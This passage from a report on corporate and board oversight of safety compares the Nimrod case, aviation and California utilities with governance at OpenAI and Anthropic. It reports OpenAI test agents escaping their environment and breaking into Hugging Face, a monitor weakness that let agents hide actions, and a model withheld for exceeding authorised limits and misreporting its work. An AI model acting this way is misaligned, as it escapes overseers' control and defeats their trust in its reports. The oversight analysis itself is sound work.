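The work began at BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, which had to list and assess each hazard. Parallel Project Training's summary of the findings, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, and 30 percent "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. A fire at the hot duct was in both groups. Yet at the 2004 handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job properly and that the others could sign.

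The ministry's Nimrod project team, the customer, had given the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision, and it accepted BAE's work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how little the ministry reviewed or challenged what it had bought. The team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself, on a basis Haddon-Cave considered badly flawed.

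QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and the last organisation in a position to object. It sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ gave its approval without reading BAE's reports.

Each party had a reason to rely on the others. BAE knew that the project team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, would look at its work. The project team knew that BAE understood the aircraft and that QinetiQ had raised no objection. QinetiQ could assume that BAE and the project team had dealt with the details. Each approval made the safety case look more reliable, although the evidence behind it had not improved. If an AI model report has three signatures, the board should ask what each signatory read.

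Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. BP made much the same mistake. A fleet with a good record can still be at risk of a rare fire.

The Review found similar faults in safety cases generally. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists several of them. People write the case to reach the answer everyone wants, that the equipment is safe. Auditors check whether the writers followed the right procedure, not whether the result is correct. The finished document then goes unused while the equipment ages. An auditor of an AI developer could easily check only procedure too, confirming that the company held every meeting its framework requires without asking whether its tests were any good.

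Safety cases may still work. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* points out that the British military had introduced them only in 2002 and that other industries had also struggled at first. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, easier to understand and, where possible, written by the people who run the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014), a regulator that the government set up in 2010 in response to the Review.

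The most useful page of the Nimrod safety case for a director would have been a list of the open hazards, which a director could understand without knowing aircraft design. An AI company's board could ask for a similar list to accompany a model report, showing which risks the staff haven't finished assessing and who approved the launch anyway.

### Aviation's accountable executive

After the Nimrod Review, the British forces began to name senior officers who answer personally for the safety of particular aircraft. Civil aviation has a similar role, the *accountable executive*. In the United States, the role is established by 14 CFR Part 5, the federal rules on *safety management systems*. A safety management system is an organised way to look for hazards, decide what to do about them and check that the solution works.

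The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required airlines to have safety management systems in 2015. In 2024 it extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tours and the main aircraft manufacturers. Lexaris' *14 CFR Part 5* shows that the rule covers manufacturers that hold a production certificate (permission to build a product) and also hold or license the approval for its design. It also covers some companies that license their designs to others. Congress ordered the change for manufacturers after the two crashes that led shareholders to sue Boeing's board. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to get their systems running.

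The company must name one accountable executive, who has to meet four tests. In the wording that LegalFix's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel* reproduces, this person:

- has final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows;
- controls the money those operations need;
- controls the staff they need;
- keeps ultimate responsibility for how safely they run.

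The accountable executive signs the company's safety policy, regularly reviews its safety performance and orders improvements when it is inadequate. Other managers run the system day to day and tell the executive where it falls short. The rules, as quoted by CustomsMobile, also require the company to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. An engineer who finds a cracked part therefore knows who may approve flying with it, and an investigator can later find out who approved it.

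The four tests explain why the job goes to an executive and not to the board or a safety manager. Directors act as a group and meet only occasionally. No single director can move engineers to another project or pay for a new inspection, and if a dozen people sign a policy, each can say that it was someone else's subject. A safety manager may understand the danger perfectly but be unable to do anything about it without asking for money. Someone who passes all four tests can't blame a lack of resources, because allocating them is part of their job.

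The arrangement leaves the board free to judge the executive, because directors who had signed the safety policy would find it harder to say later that it was failing.

The weakness of relying on an accountable executive is that the person with final authority over the company's operations is usually also under the most pressure to deliver aircraft or fly on time. The executive's signature doesn't guarantee that any particular aircraft is safe, and an executive can sign an impressive policy and then ignore it. FAA inspectors are supposed to notice this, because they check how the safety management system performs as part of their routine supervision. The rules don't give the board a comparable job, so it has to work out for itself how to make sure the executive follows the policy.

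At Anthropic, the chief executive would probably pass the four tests. The Responsible Scaling Officer would pass only if the officer controlled the necessary money and staff. A developer that wanted to copy aviation would name its chief executive as the person accountable for safety and have the safety officer advise. This would prevent the chief executive from treating safety as someone else's responsibility, though it might look like a demotion for the safety officer.

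### California's certificate for power companies

California goes further than the FAA in telling boards how to organise themselves, and it offers them money to do so. The state's power lines have started some of its worst wildfires. A 2019 law, AB 1054, lets a power company apply each year to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) for a safety certification, now called a *certificate*.

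The company must meet seven requirements. It needs an approved plan for preventing wildfires and must be carrying it out. It must agree to act on the findings of an outside assessment of its safety culture. Its board needs a safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience, and the company must report on safety at board level to the state's utilities regulator. The other two requirements concern executives' pay, which must reward safety. Energy Safety sets criteria for the structure of that pay. When it released draft guidelines in 2026, the office explained that it doesn't set or approve the salaries themselves.

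Under the last requirement, the company must tell the state every quarter how its wildfire plan is going, what the safety committee recommended and what the company did about the committee's previous recommendations. If Energy Safety has reason to doubt the truth of a notification, it must carry out an audit. None of the AI laws lets a regulator track a board committee's recommendations from quarter to quarter. Directors who know that the state will read their recommendations have good reason to make some, but they may prefer ones that the company can easily carry out.

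A director doesn't have to sign the notification. A vice president for regulatory affairs at PG&E sent *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Quarterly Notification* (2026) in August. Some other safety reports have to be verified by an officer of the company, as PG&E's report on a power cut that it had imposed to prevent fires was (PG&E, 2025). The officer normally verifies a report by signing a declaration under penalty of perjury. The regulator can fine a utility up to $100,000 for each offence, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence.

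### What the certificate is worth

When a utility's equipment starts a wildfire, the company can owe billions of dollars to people who lost their homes. It then asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to recover the cost through customers' bills. The CPUC must allow this if the company acted as a reasonable utility would have with the information it had at the time, and otherwise the shareholders pay.

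The certificate changes who has to prove what. The CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2025) goes through the steps:

1. A company that had no valid certificate when the fire started must show that it probably acted reasonably.
2. If the company had one, the commission assumes that it acted reasonably unless someone else in the case, such as a consumer group, creates "a serious doubt".
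3. Once someone does, the company must dispel the doubt and prove that its conduct was reasonable.

Consumer groups therefore have to find a serious problem in the records of a company that knows its own equipment far better than they do. They can still win, but it is harder than if the company had to make its case first.

A state wildfire fund helps to pay large claims, and a company that acted unreasonably may have to pay the fund back. The law normally caps that repayment if the company has a certificate. Southern California Edison may have to repay the fund over the Eaton fire of January 2025, which killed 19 people. Investigators said that an Edison line, out of use since 1971, had started the fire. The damage may reach tens of billions of dollars, but Edison's share would be at most $4.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity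 rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026).

### Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is the hardest test of whether certificates are good evidence of safety. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire. PG&E's *2025 Dixie Kincade FAQs* (2025) states that the company held certifications when the Kincade Fire began in 2019 and when the Dixie Fire began in 2021.

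A pine tree fell on PG&E's lines and started the Dixie Fire, which burned more than 960,000 acres. PG&E's workers took several hours to respond to the first sign of trouble, Insurance Journal (2023) reports. The regulator proposed a $45 million penalty, including $40 million to digitize the company's records, according to Reuters. PG&E didn't contest three allegations about its records and procedures, which were unrelated to the cause of the fire.

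Six months after the Dixie Fire began, the state certified PG&E again. Energy Safety (2022) said that the company had documented the steps the law required, but that this did not mean it had done everything possible to prevent fires. Energy Safety (2024) certified the company again with the same warning. In the latest round, the agency certified PG&E, Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric and the much smaller Bear Valley Electric Service.

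PG&E has continued to have trouble with its regulator. After the Mosquito Fire of 2022, investigators alleged that it had failed to make certain repairs, reported the fire two days late and destroyed a pole before they could examine it. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E should pay $22 million for Mosquito fire violations, regulators say* (2026) describes a proposed settlement of these allegations. The investigators did not think the missing repairs had caused the fire. PG&E blamed the loss of the pole on poor internal coordination and said the pole had nothing to do with the fire.

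The state also sought its own view of PG&E. Through an agreement with the governor's office, the consulting firm Filsinger Energy Partners (2025) worked at the company as an "operational observer". This role resembles that of BP's independent monitor, except that the firm reports to the state. The use of an observer suggests that the board's safety committee was not enough to reassure the governor.

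The certificates may soon be very valuable to PG&E. On 13 November 2026 the CPUC issued a proposed decision that would let the company recover costs from the Kincade and Dixie fires (CPUC, *New Filings*, 2026). Customers would pay $1.7 billion (Van Derbeken, *Ratepayers on the hook for $1.7 billion unpaid bill*). The proposal rejected consumer advocates' argument that PG&E had been negligent, and the commissioners had not yet voted on it in late November. The presumption may not have decided the case, since PG&E might have proved that it acted reasonably without it. But the company had a strong incentive to keep its certificate, whatever its directors thought of the committee.

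### Paying for structure

The obvious criticism is that the state rewards a company for having the right committees, plans and pay rules, not for preventing fires. Energy Safety largely concedes this, saying that a certificate doesn't even show that a company is fully complying with its own wildfire plan. The Los Angeles Times reported that Edison's parent company raised its top executives' pay, although they had been responsible for the safety of its lines before the Eaton fire, so a rule about how pay is structured evidently doesn't prevent such raises.

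If customers pay for the damage, the company also has less reason to prevent it. Jamie Court, the president of Consumer Watchdog, makes this argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026) against the utilities' separate proposal to permanently limit what shareholders pay. The companies answer that the risk of huge fire bills raises their borrowing costs, and that customers end up paying the extra interest. Edison says such a limit wouldn't weaken its attention to safety.

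There is a reasonable case for rewarding structure. Whether a fire becomes a catastrophe depends partly on wind and drought, so a careful company can still have a terrible year, and luck can protect a careless one for a decade, as with the two refineries. A state that took away a company's protection after every large fire would often punish bad luck. The state can at least verify that a committee exists and that its members have worked in safety.

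Energy Safety could improve the certificate by making it depend on leading indicators that its inspectors have checked, such as how many dangerous trees remain near power lines and how many urgent repairs are late. To get its legal protection, the company would then have to do work on the lines as well as submit documents.

It is hard to know whether the certificates have made anyone safer, because the three big companies normally all have one and there is no similar company without one to compare them with. The companies have also buried lines, trimmed trees and cut power on windy days, partly because of other rules and the fear of bankruptcy. The law has clearly persuaded boards to set up safety committees, but a legislature thinking of offering AI developers similar protection in return for a board committee should first want to know whether those committees have prevented fires.

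### Signatures, checks and penalties

| Setting | Who signs | On what evidence | Who checks | What a false statement costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP's refineries after the Baker panel | Nobody specified; the board reports publicly on progress | Leading and lagging indicators, and audits | An independent monitor, who reports to the board for at least five years | No penalty in the panel's recommendations |
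| Nimrod safety case | The ministry's project team, with QinetiQ's approval | BAE's reports, which left many hazards open or unclassified | QinetiQ, which did not read the reports | Public criticism in the Nimrod Review, after the accident |
| American civil aviation | The accountable executive signs the safety policy | Hazard reports, risk assessments and performance reviews | FAA inspectors | Possible prosecution under 18 U.S.C. 1001 for a knowing falsehood |
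| California power companies | An officer verifies some safety reports; at PG&E, a vice president sends the quarterly notification | The wildfire plan, the safety committee's recommendations and the company's response to them | Energy Safety, which must audit a notification if it has reason to doubt it | Up to $100,000 per offence from the CPUC; possible perjury charges for a verified report |

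## How AI developers organise board oversight of safety

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own board oversight of safety, whereas power companies in California have board safety committees partly because the state rewards them for it. OpenAI later had to make promises about its safety committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee can halt the release of a model. At Anthropic, two executives normally decide whether to release a model, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors who oversee them. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, directors need the support of powerful founders to keep their seats.

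### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

The directors gave almost no details at the time. One of them, Helen Toner, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She said Altman had also not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, OpenAI's directors had much the same problem as Boeing's, who heard about safety when executives chose to raise it.

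OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the decision last. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by OpenAI's staff, venture capitalists and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. The dismissal seemed likely to destroy a valuation of more than $80 billion, and the staff held valuable shares. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

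The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, though his conduct had not required them to dismiss him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not concern about the safety of the company's products. That finding doesn't contradict Toner, who complained that Altman had described the company's safety processes inaccurately. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check her account against the evidence.

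The 2023 episode suggests that a board will struggle to enforce a decision that staff and investors refuse to accept. It doesn't prove that a board can't stop a model release, because no release was at stake. The directors had also asked everyone to trust them without evidence. A board that halted a model and could point to alarming test results would probably get more support, at least from employees who worry about safety.

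### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). Five company experts also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security, so several members would have been reviewing their own work. Altman left the committee later that year, and in September 2024 the board passed a resolution that set out the committee's authority.

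Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's safety panel. The panel has four members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general had a say in the change because she represents the people whom a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her conditions. They largely match those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025),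 which OpenAI signed. On the committee, OpenAI agreed that:

- it belongs to the nonprofit and not to the company that sells the models;
- it oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models;
- it can require safeguards, up to and including a halt to a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds;
- a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security;
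- its chair is not a director of the company, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees and receives whatever the directors receive;
- the nonprofit will tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The power to stop a model that is within the thresholds matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds before anyone has seen the model, and a new model may be dangerous in a way they don't cover. Without this power, management could answer any objection by pointing out that the model was within the thresholds.

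Kolter's right to information covers only what the company's board receives, so it won't help him if management doesn't tell the directors about a failed safeguard. The committee can review the company's practices and ask its own questions, but to find such a failure it would have to know what to ask.

OpenAI's senior executives must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the safety committee, so an official who wanted to know whether that committee had objected to a model would have to ask for a separate meeting or rely on what the executives said.

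The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Under these terms, the committee could demand engineers to help it examine a model, but this doesn't mean it has done so.

### Overlapping boards and a new member

When OpenAI made these promises, Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted an outside expert, Bartlett, who expected a "pretty active role" for the committee. He also thought that how much the nonprofit and company boards would overlap was a big question. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed the restructuring, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter by September 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards that summer. Both run companies that are large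 enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

The overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors, because the directors would mostly be removing themselves. It also affects the committee, because a board normally chooses its own committees' members, and most of the people choosing here are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must give notice before it changes the committee's authority, but not before it changes the members. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a change of members.

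OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board and the safety committee. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. That seems to satisfy Delaware, which asked for two directors who don't serve on the company's board. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which, read strictly, could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. That objection would be rather pedantic, since the appointment does what both attorneys general wanted.

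Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He described these figures as statements of his subjective beliefs, not outputs of a precise model. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

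Few companies appoint a director who has just published such an opinion of their industry. Christiano is presumably more willing than most directors to vote against a release, and he can evaluate technical evidence that a director from another field would have to take on trust. But he is only one committee member. Some of what he sees will also be confidential, so outsiders can't apply his own test to his work.

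### What the committee has done with its powers

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Not For Private Gain quotes his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company hadn't pushed back when the committee used its authority.

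Kolter's sworn testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than receive presentations. He described questions that take time to answer, which is how effective oversight often works. He didn't say which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what changed as a result. The absence of pushback is hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept.

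The committee's power over releases would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from OpenAI's own technical report, shows that many decisions came before any release. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not have to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The programs that monitor the models' reasoning were not running during these tests.

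No release was imminent, so a committee that waited for a model's final review would have learned of these events too late. The committee's authority extends to development, so it could have set rules for such tests or asked for reports of every escape. Not For Private Gain has not established whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

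The group also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and reconstructing a month of activity by hundreds of agents would take more time than they have. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI has forgotten what the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have meant something narrower.

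### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* gives the safety committee a less prominent role than the undertakings do. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*, but it is the one OpenAI can be penalised for breaking under SB 53.

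OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after placing the model in its highest category of cyber risk. The company had said it would update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that category, because the framework set no safeguards for such models. In August it announced that it would make the update and slow some training in the meantime, but it had not finished the update when it classified Astra. The committee therefore had no written standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

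Kolter's testimony implies that the committee reviews models before release. If it reviewed Astra, it either approved the model or chose not to use its power to stop the release. But Kolter testified four months before the release, so he can't have been describing what the committee asked for in Astra's case.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on the trade-off developers face between making a model respect its limits and making it keep working when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult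 tasks.

It is unclear whether the committee, which Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier, influenced the decision. Jain doesn't mention the board in the explanation CBS News reports. Management may have made the decision alone, the committee may have insisted on it, or managers may have expected the committee to object and acted first. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can give up a release for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence on whether the board could have forced unwilling executives to do so.

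### Anthropic's trust, founders and directors

Anthropic has tried to influence who sits on its board instead of giving a committee a veto. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A special class of shares lets the trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.

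NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought that Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they would first have to persuade their appointees on the board to act. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time. This process could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is badly suited to stopping a launch planned for next week.

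The directors the trust chose include Vas Narasimhan, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee. He is a physician and the head of Novartis, and Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies have to convince regulators with evidence the regulators can examine, so this experience is useful for judging safety statements. The committee's only other member is Chris Liddell, a former White House official, so if either is absent, one director has to ask all the questions.

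Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Founder LLC holds the co-founders' special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. No single founder has the control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, but the seven have worked together for years and might not disagree often.

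Before the listing, the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the trust's agreement might leave it without real power against shareholders. According to the prospectus, outside investors don't have the votes to control the company, which answers part of this concern. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical commentary on the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes only on certain special matters, and the number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity.

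If that reading is right, Anthropic has protected its trust from the kind of investor pressure that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI, but not from an alliance of executives and staff. That would make the trust most secure when it agrees with the people it is supposed to check. The design may be partly deliberate, because trustees can be wrong too, and the founders might say they understand the company's models better than five outsiders do.

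Much also depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees, which could mean that they care about the mission or that they are less independent than they look. thezvi thinks the trust resembles a good-governance body more than an AI safety body. Such trustees would probably choose competent directors, but might not notice that a biological-weapons evaluation was weak.

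Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board's nominating and governance committee, which helps choose directors. Nasdaq requires most listed companies to keep executives off that committee but exempts those with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust, which was created to make the board more independent, has power over the board. Reuters reports that Anthropic is using the exemption.

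Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Shareholders will then need longer to replace the board, and the trust will no longer have a rival with half the votes.

### Who decides under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's board has had the right to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version in 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced that version, compared the policy to safety testing in the car and aviation industries. Version 3, in force since February 2026, keeps the board's approval right. Anthropic has amended the policy since then, and one amendment in May changed the threshold for novel weapons.

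Two executives still approve most of Anthropic's Risk Reports by themselves. The board and the trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that competitors' models already pose. This exception is well chosen. A company that makes this argument admits that the danger may be serious and asks permission to proceed because others would anyway, and executives under competitive pressure are poor judges of whether the argument is true.

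*The Filing*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, adds that the trust approves outside reviewers and gets regular safety briefings. The post doesn't describe the briefings, and their value would depend on whether trustees can question the people who ran the tests.

Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's directors could still stop a release, because under Delaware law executives work under the board's direction. Anthropic differs from OpenAI in what happens if directors do nothing. If OpenAI's approval right covers releases, a model has to wait until the committee is satisfied. An Anthropic model normally goes ahead unless a director notices a problem, persuades colleagues and gets a vote in time. Directors who are busy or unsure tend to do nothing, so this difference may matter more than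 anything in the share structure.

The table compares the two companies.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board, with its safety and risk committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Four in 2025, including Kolter (chair) and Nakasone; Christiano joined in September 2026 | Seven directors; Narasimhan and Liddell form the committee | Designed for five trustees; Neil "Buddy" Shah is chair |
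| What it can decide | Can require safeguards or halt a release; has an approval right over safety actions, in a contract that was undisclosed in September 2026 | Approves changes to the scaling policy, and Risk Reports that rely on competitors' models posing a similar danger | Elects and removes four directors; approves the same Risk Reports as the board; can demand outside review |
| What it only hears about or advises on | Not specified in the undertakings | Other Risk Reports, after executives approve them | Changes to the scaling policy, and other Risk Reports |
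| What it receives, and how often | The chair gets whatever the company's board gets, with no separate timetable in the undertakings | Risk Reports every three to six months; a quarterly update on staff reports of broken rules | Risk Reports every three to six months; safety briefings, according to *The Filing* |
| Who controls its seats | The nonprofit's board | The trust for four directors; the founders' share dominates elections for the other three | Founders helped to choose the first trustees |

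### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other three developers that signed the White House accord are part of, or attached to, much larger businesses. In 2025 neither Google's parent company, Alphabet, nor Meta had a board committee devoted to AI safety. Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee and Meta's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee each dealt with risks across the whole company. American stock exchange rules require a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, and SpaceX is now listed too. Each company therefore has, or will soon need, a committee that could take on the job the accord describes.

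An audit committee has some advantages in overseeing safety. It is used to receiving reports from internal and external auditors, asking whether controls work and following up until someone fixes them. The EU code also accepts a risk or audit committee as the overseer. But audit committee members usually know more about accounts than about biology or machine learning, and at Alphabet they would have to fit AI safety in among advertising, privacy and competition cases. Blue Bell's directors regularly discussed operations but allegedly heard little about listeria. Making an audit committee responsible for "risk" is not enough unless management must also report to it on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents.

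OpenAI also has to choose where to send the accord's audit reports. It promised California that the company's own board would have an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors, but in September Not For Private Gain could find no public confirmation that this committee existed. If OpenAI sends the reports there, the committee that learns a control has failed will not be the one with the power to halt the model. Kolter can attend both committees, which makes him the main link between them.

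Founders' votes matter more at these companies than what their committees are called. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half at Alphabet. A director who blocked a model against the founders' wishes could lose the next election. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which contrasts this with Anthropic's group of seven.

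The same article describes how Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings but couldn't force the company to respond. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. A founder with secure control can also protect directors who want to delay a product, since impatient investors can't vote them out, but only if the founder agrees with the delay.

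### Could a board stop a release?

People who think these structures work can point to OpenAI, whose committee has delayed models, apparently without a dispute. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions. If the company ignored the committee, California's attorney general could take the matter to court in San Francisco, which no one could have done for the board in 2023. Supporters can also point to Anthropic, whose trustees do not gain financially when a model is released.

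Sceptics reply that formal powers achieve little if the people holding them don't want to use them or can't make others comply. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's terms are better than earlier proposals, but she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, or could have no practical effect. Calvin is not a neutral observer, since he later helped to write Not For Private Gain's report. Kolter's testimony has since resolved part of his question in OpenAI's favour.

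The disagreement is mostly about how costly a refusal these committees and trusts could survive. A developer that delays a release by a few weeks loses some sales and a little prestige. Staff can use the time to fix the problem, and most will accept that the committee was doing its job. Blocking a flagship model entirely, against the chief executive's wishes and while competitors release theirs, might cost billions of dollars and reduce the value of employees' shares. No committee or trust at these companies is known to have tried this, and it would be much closer to the situation in which OpenAI's board lost in 2023.

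On this evidence, OpenAI's committee can probably delay a release and insist on particular safeguards. A director at any of these companies who expects to need more power than that has reason to prepare. The board can agree with management in advance on which test results would stop a launch, so that a later refusal enforces a rule the executives accepted. It can also get to know the safety staff, whose support would matter in a dispute, and ask counsel how quickly the attorney general or the trust could act. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors after Altman's dismissal that the same thing couldn't happen at his company, but a board that can never surprise its investors will find it difficult to stop the release of a profitable model.

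## How a board gets evidence beyond management's summary

A board that wants to delay a model or vouch for a statement about one needs evidence that management didn't select. Directors can get it from internal and external auditors, raw test records, incident logs, and staff who know details missing from management's presentations. Someone can limit what directors learn from any of these sources, often just by deciding what the reviewer may examine.

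### Internal audit

An internal audit team, separate from the people who run the company's controls, checks whether those controls work. To test a claim that biological-weapons filters run everywhere, an auditor would first list every platform where people can use the models. The list should come from billing or access records, because the filter team's own list could have the same gaps as the filters. The auditor would then send forbidden requests through each platform to see whether the filter catches them. One such request might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms months earlier.

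The committee should get the finding itself, the name of the executive who must fix it, and a date. Before a finding reaches the committee, an executive can prevent or soften it by leaving a subject out of the audit plan, cutting the team's budget, or arguing the finding down from "serious" to "minor". Internal auditors' professional standards address this by having the board approve the plan and the budget and decide who heads the team.

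Directors should worry when management marks safety problems as fixed and nobody has retested them. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An internal audit team could check the fixes in a few days, and the committee could ask to see the result.

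A long run of clean audits is also suspicious. Quality auditors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant praised the cleaning of a reactor head that still had substantial deposits on it.

### Private meetings and the committee's own advisers

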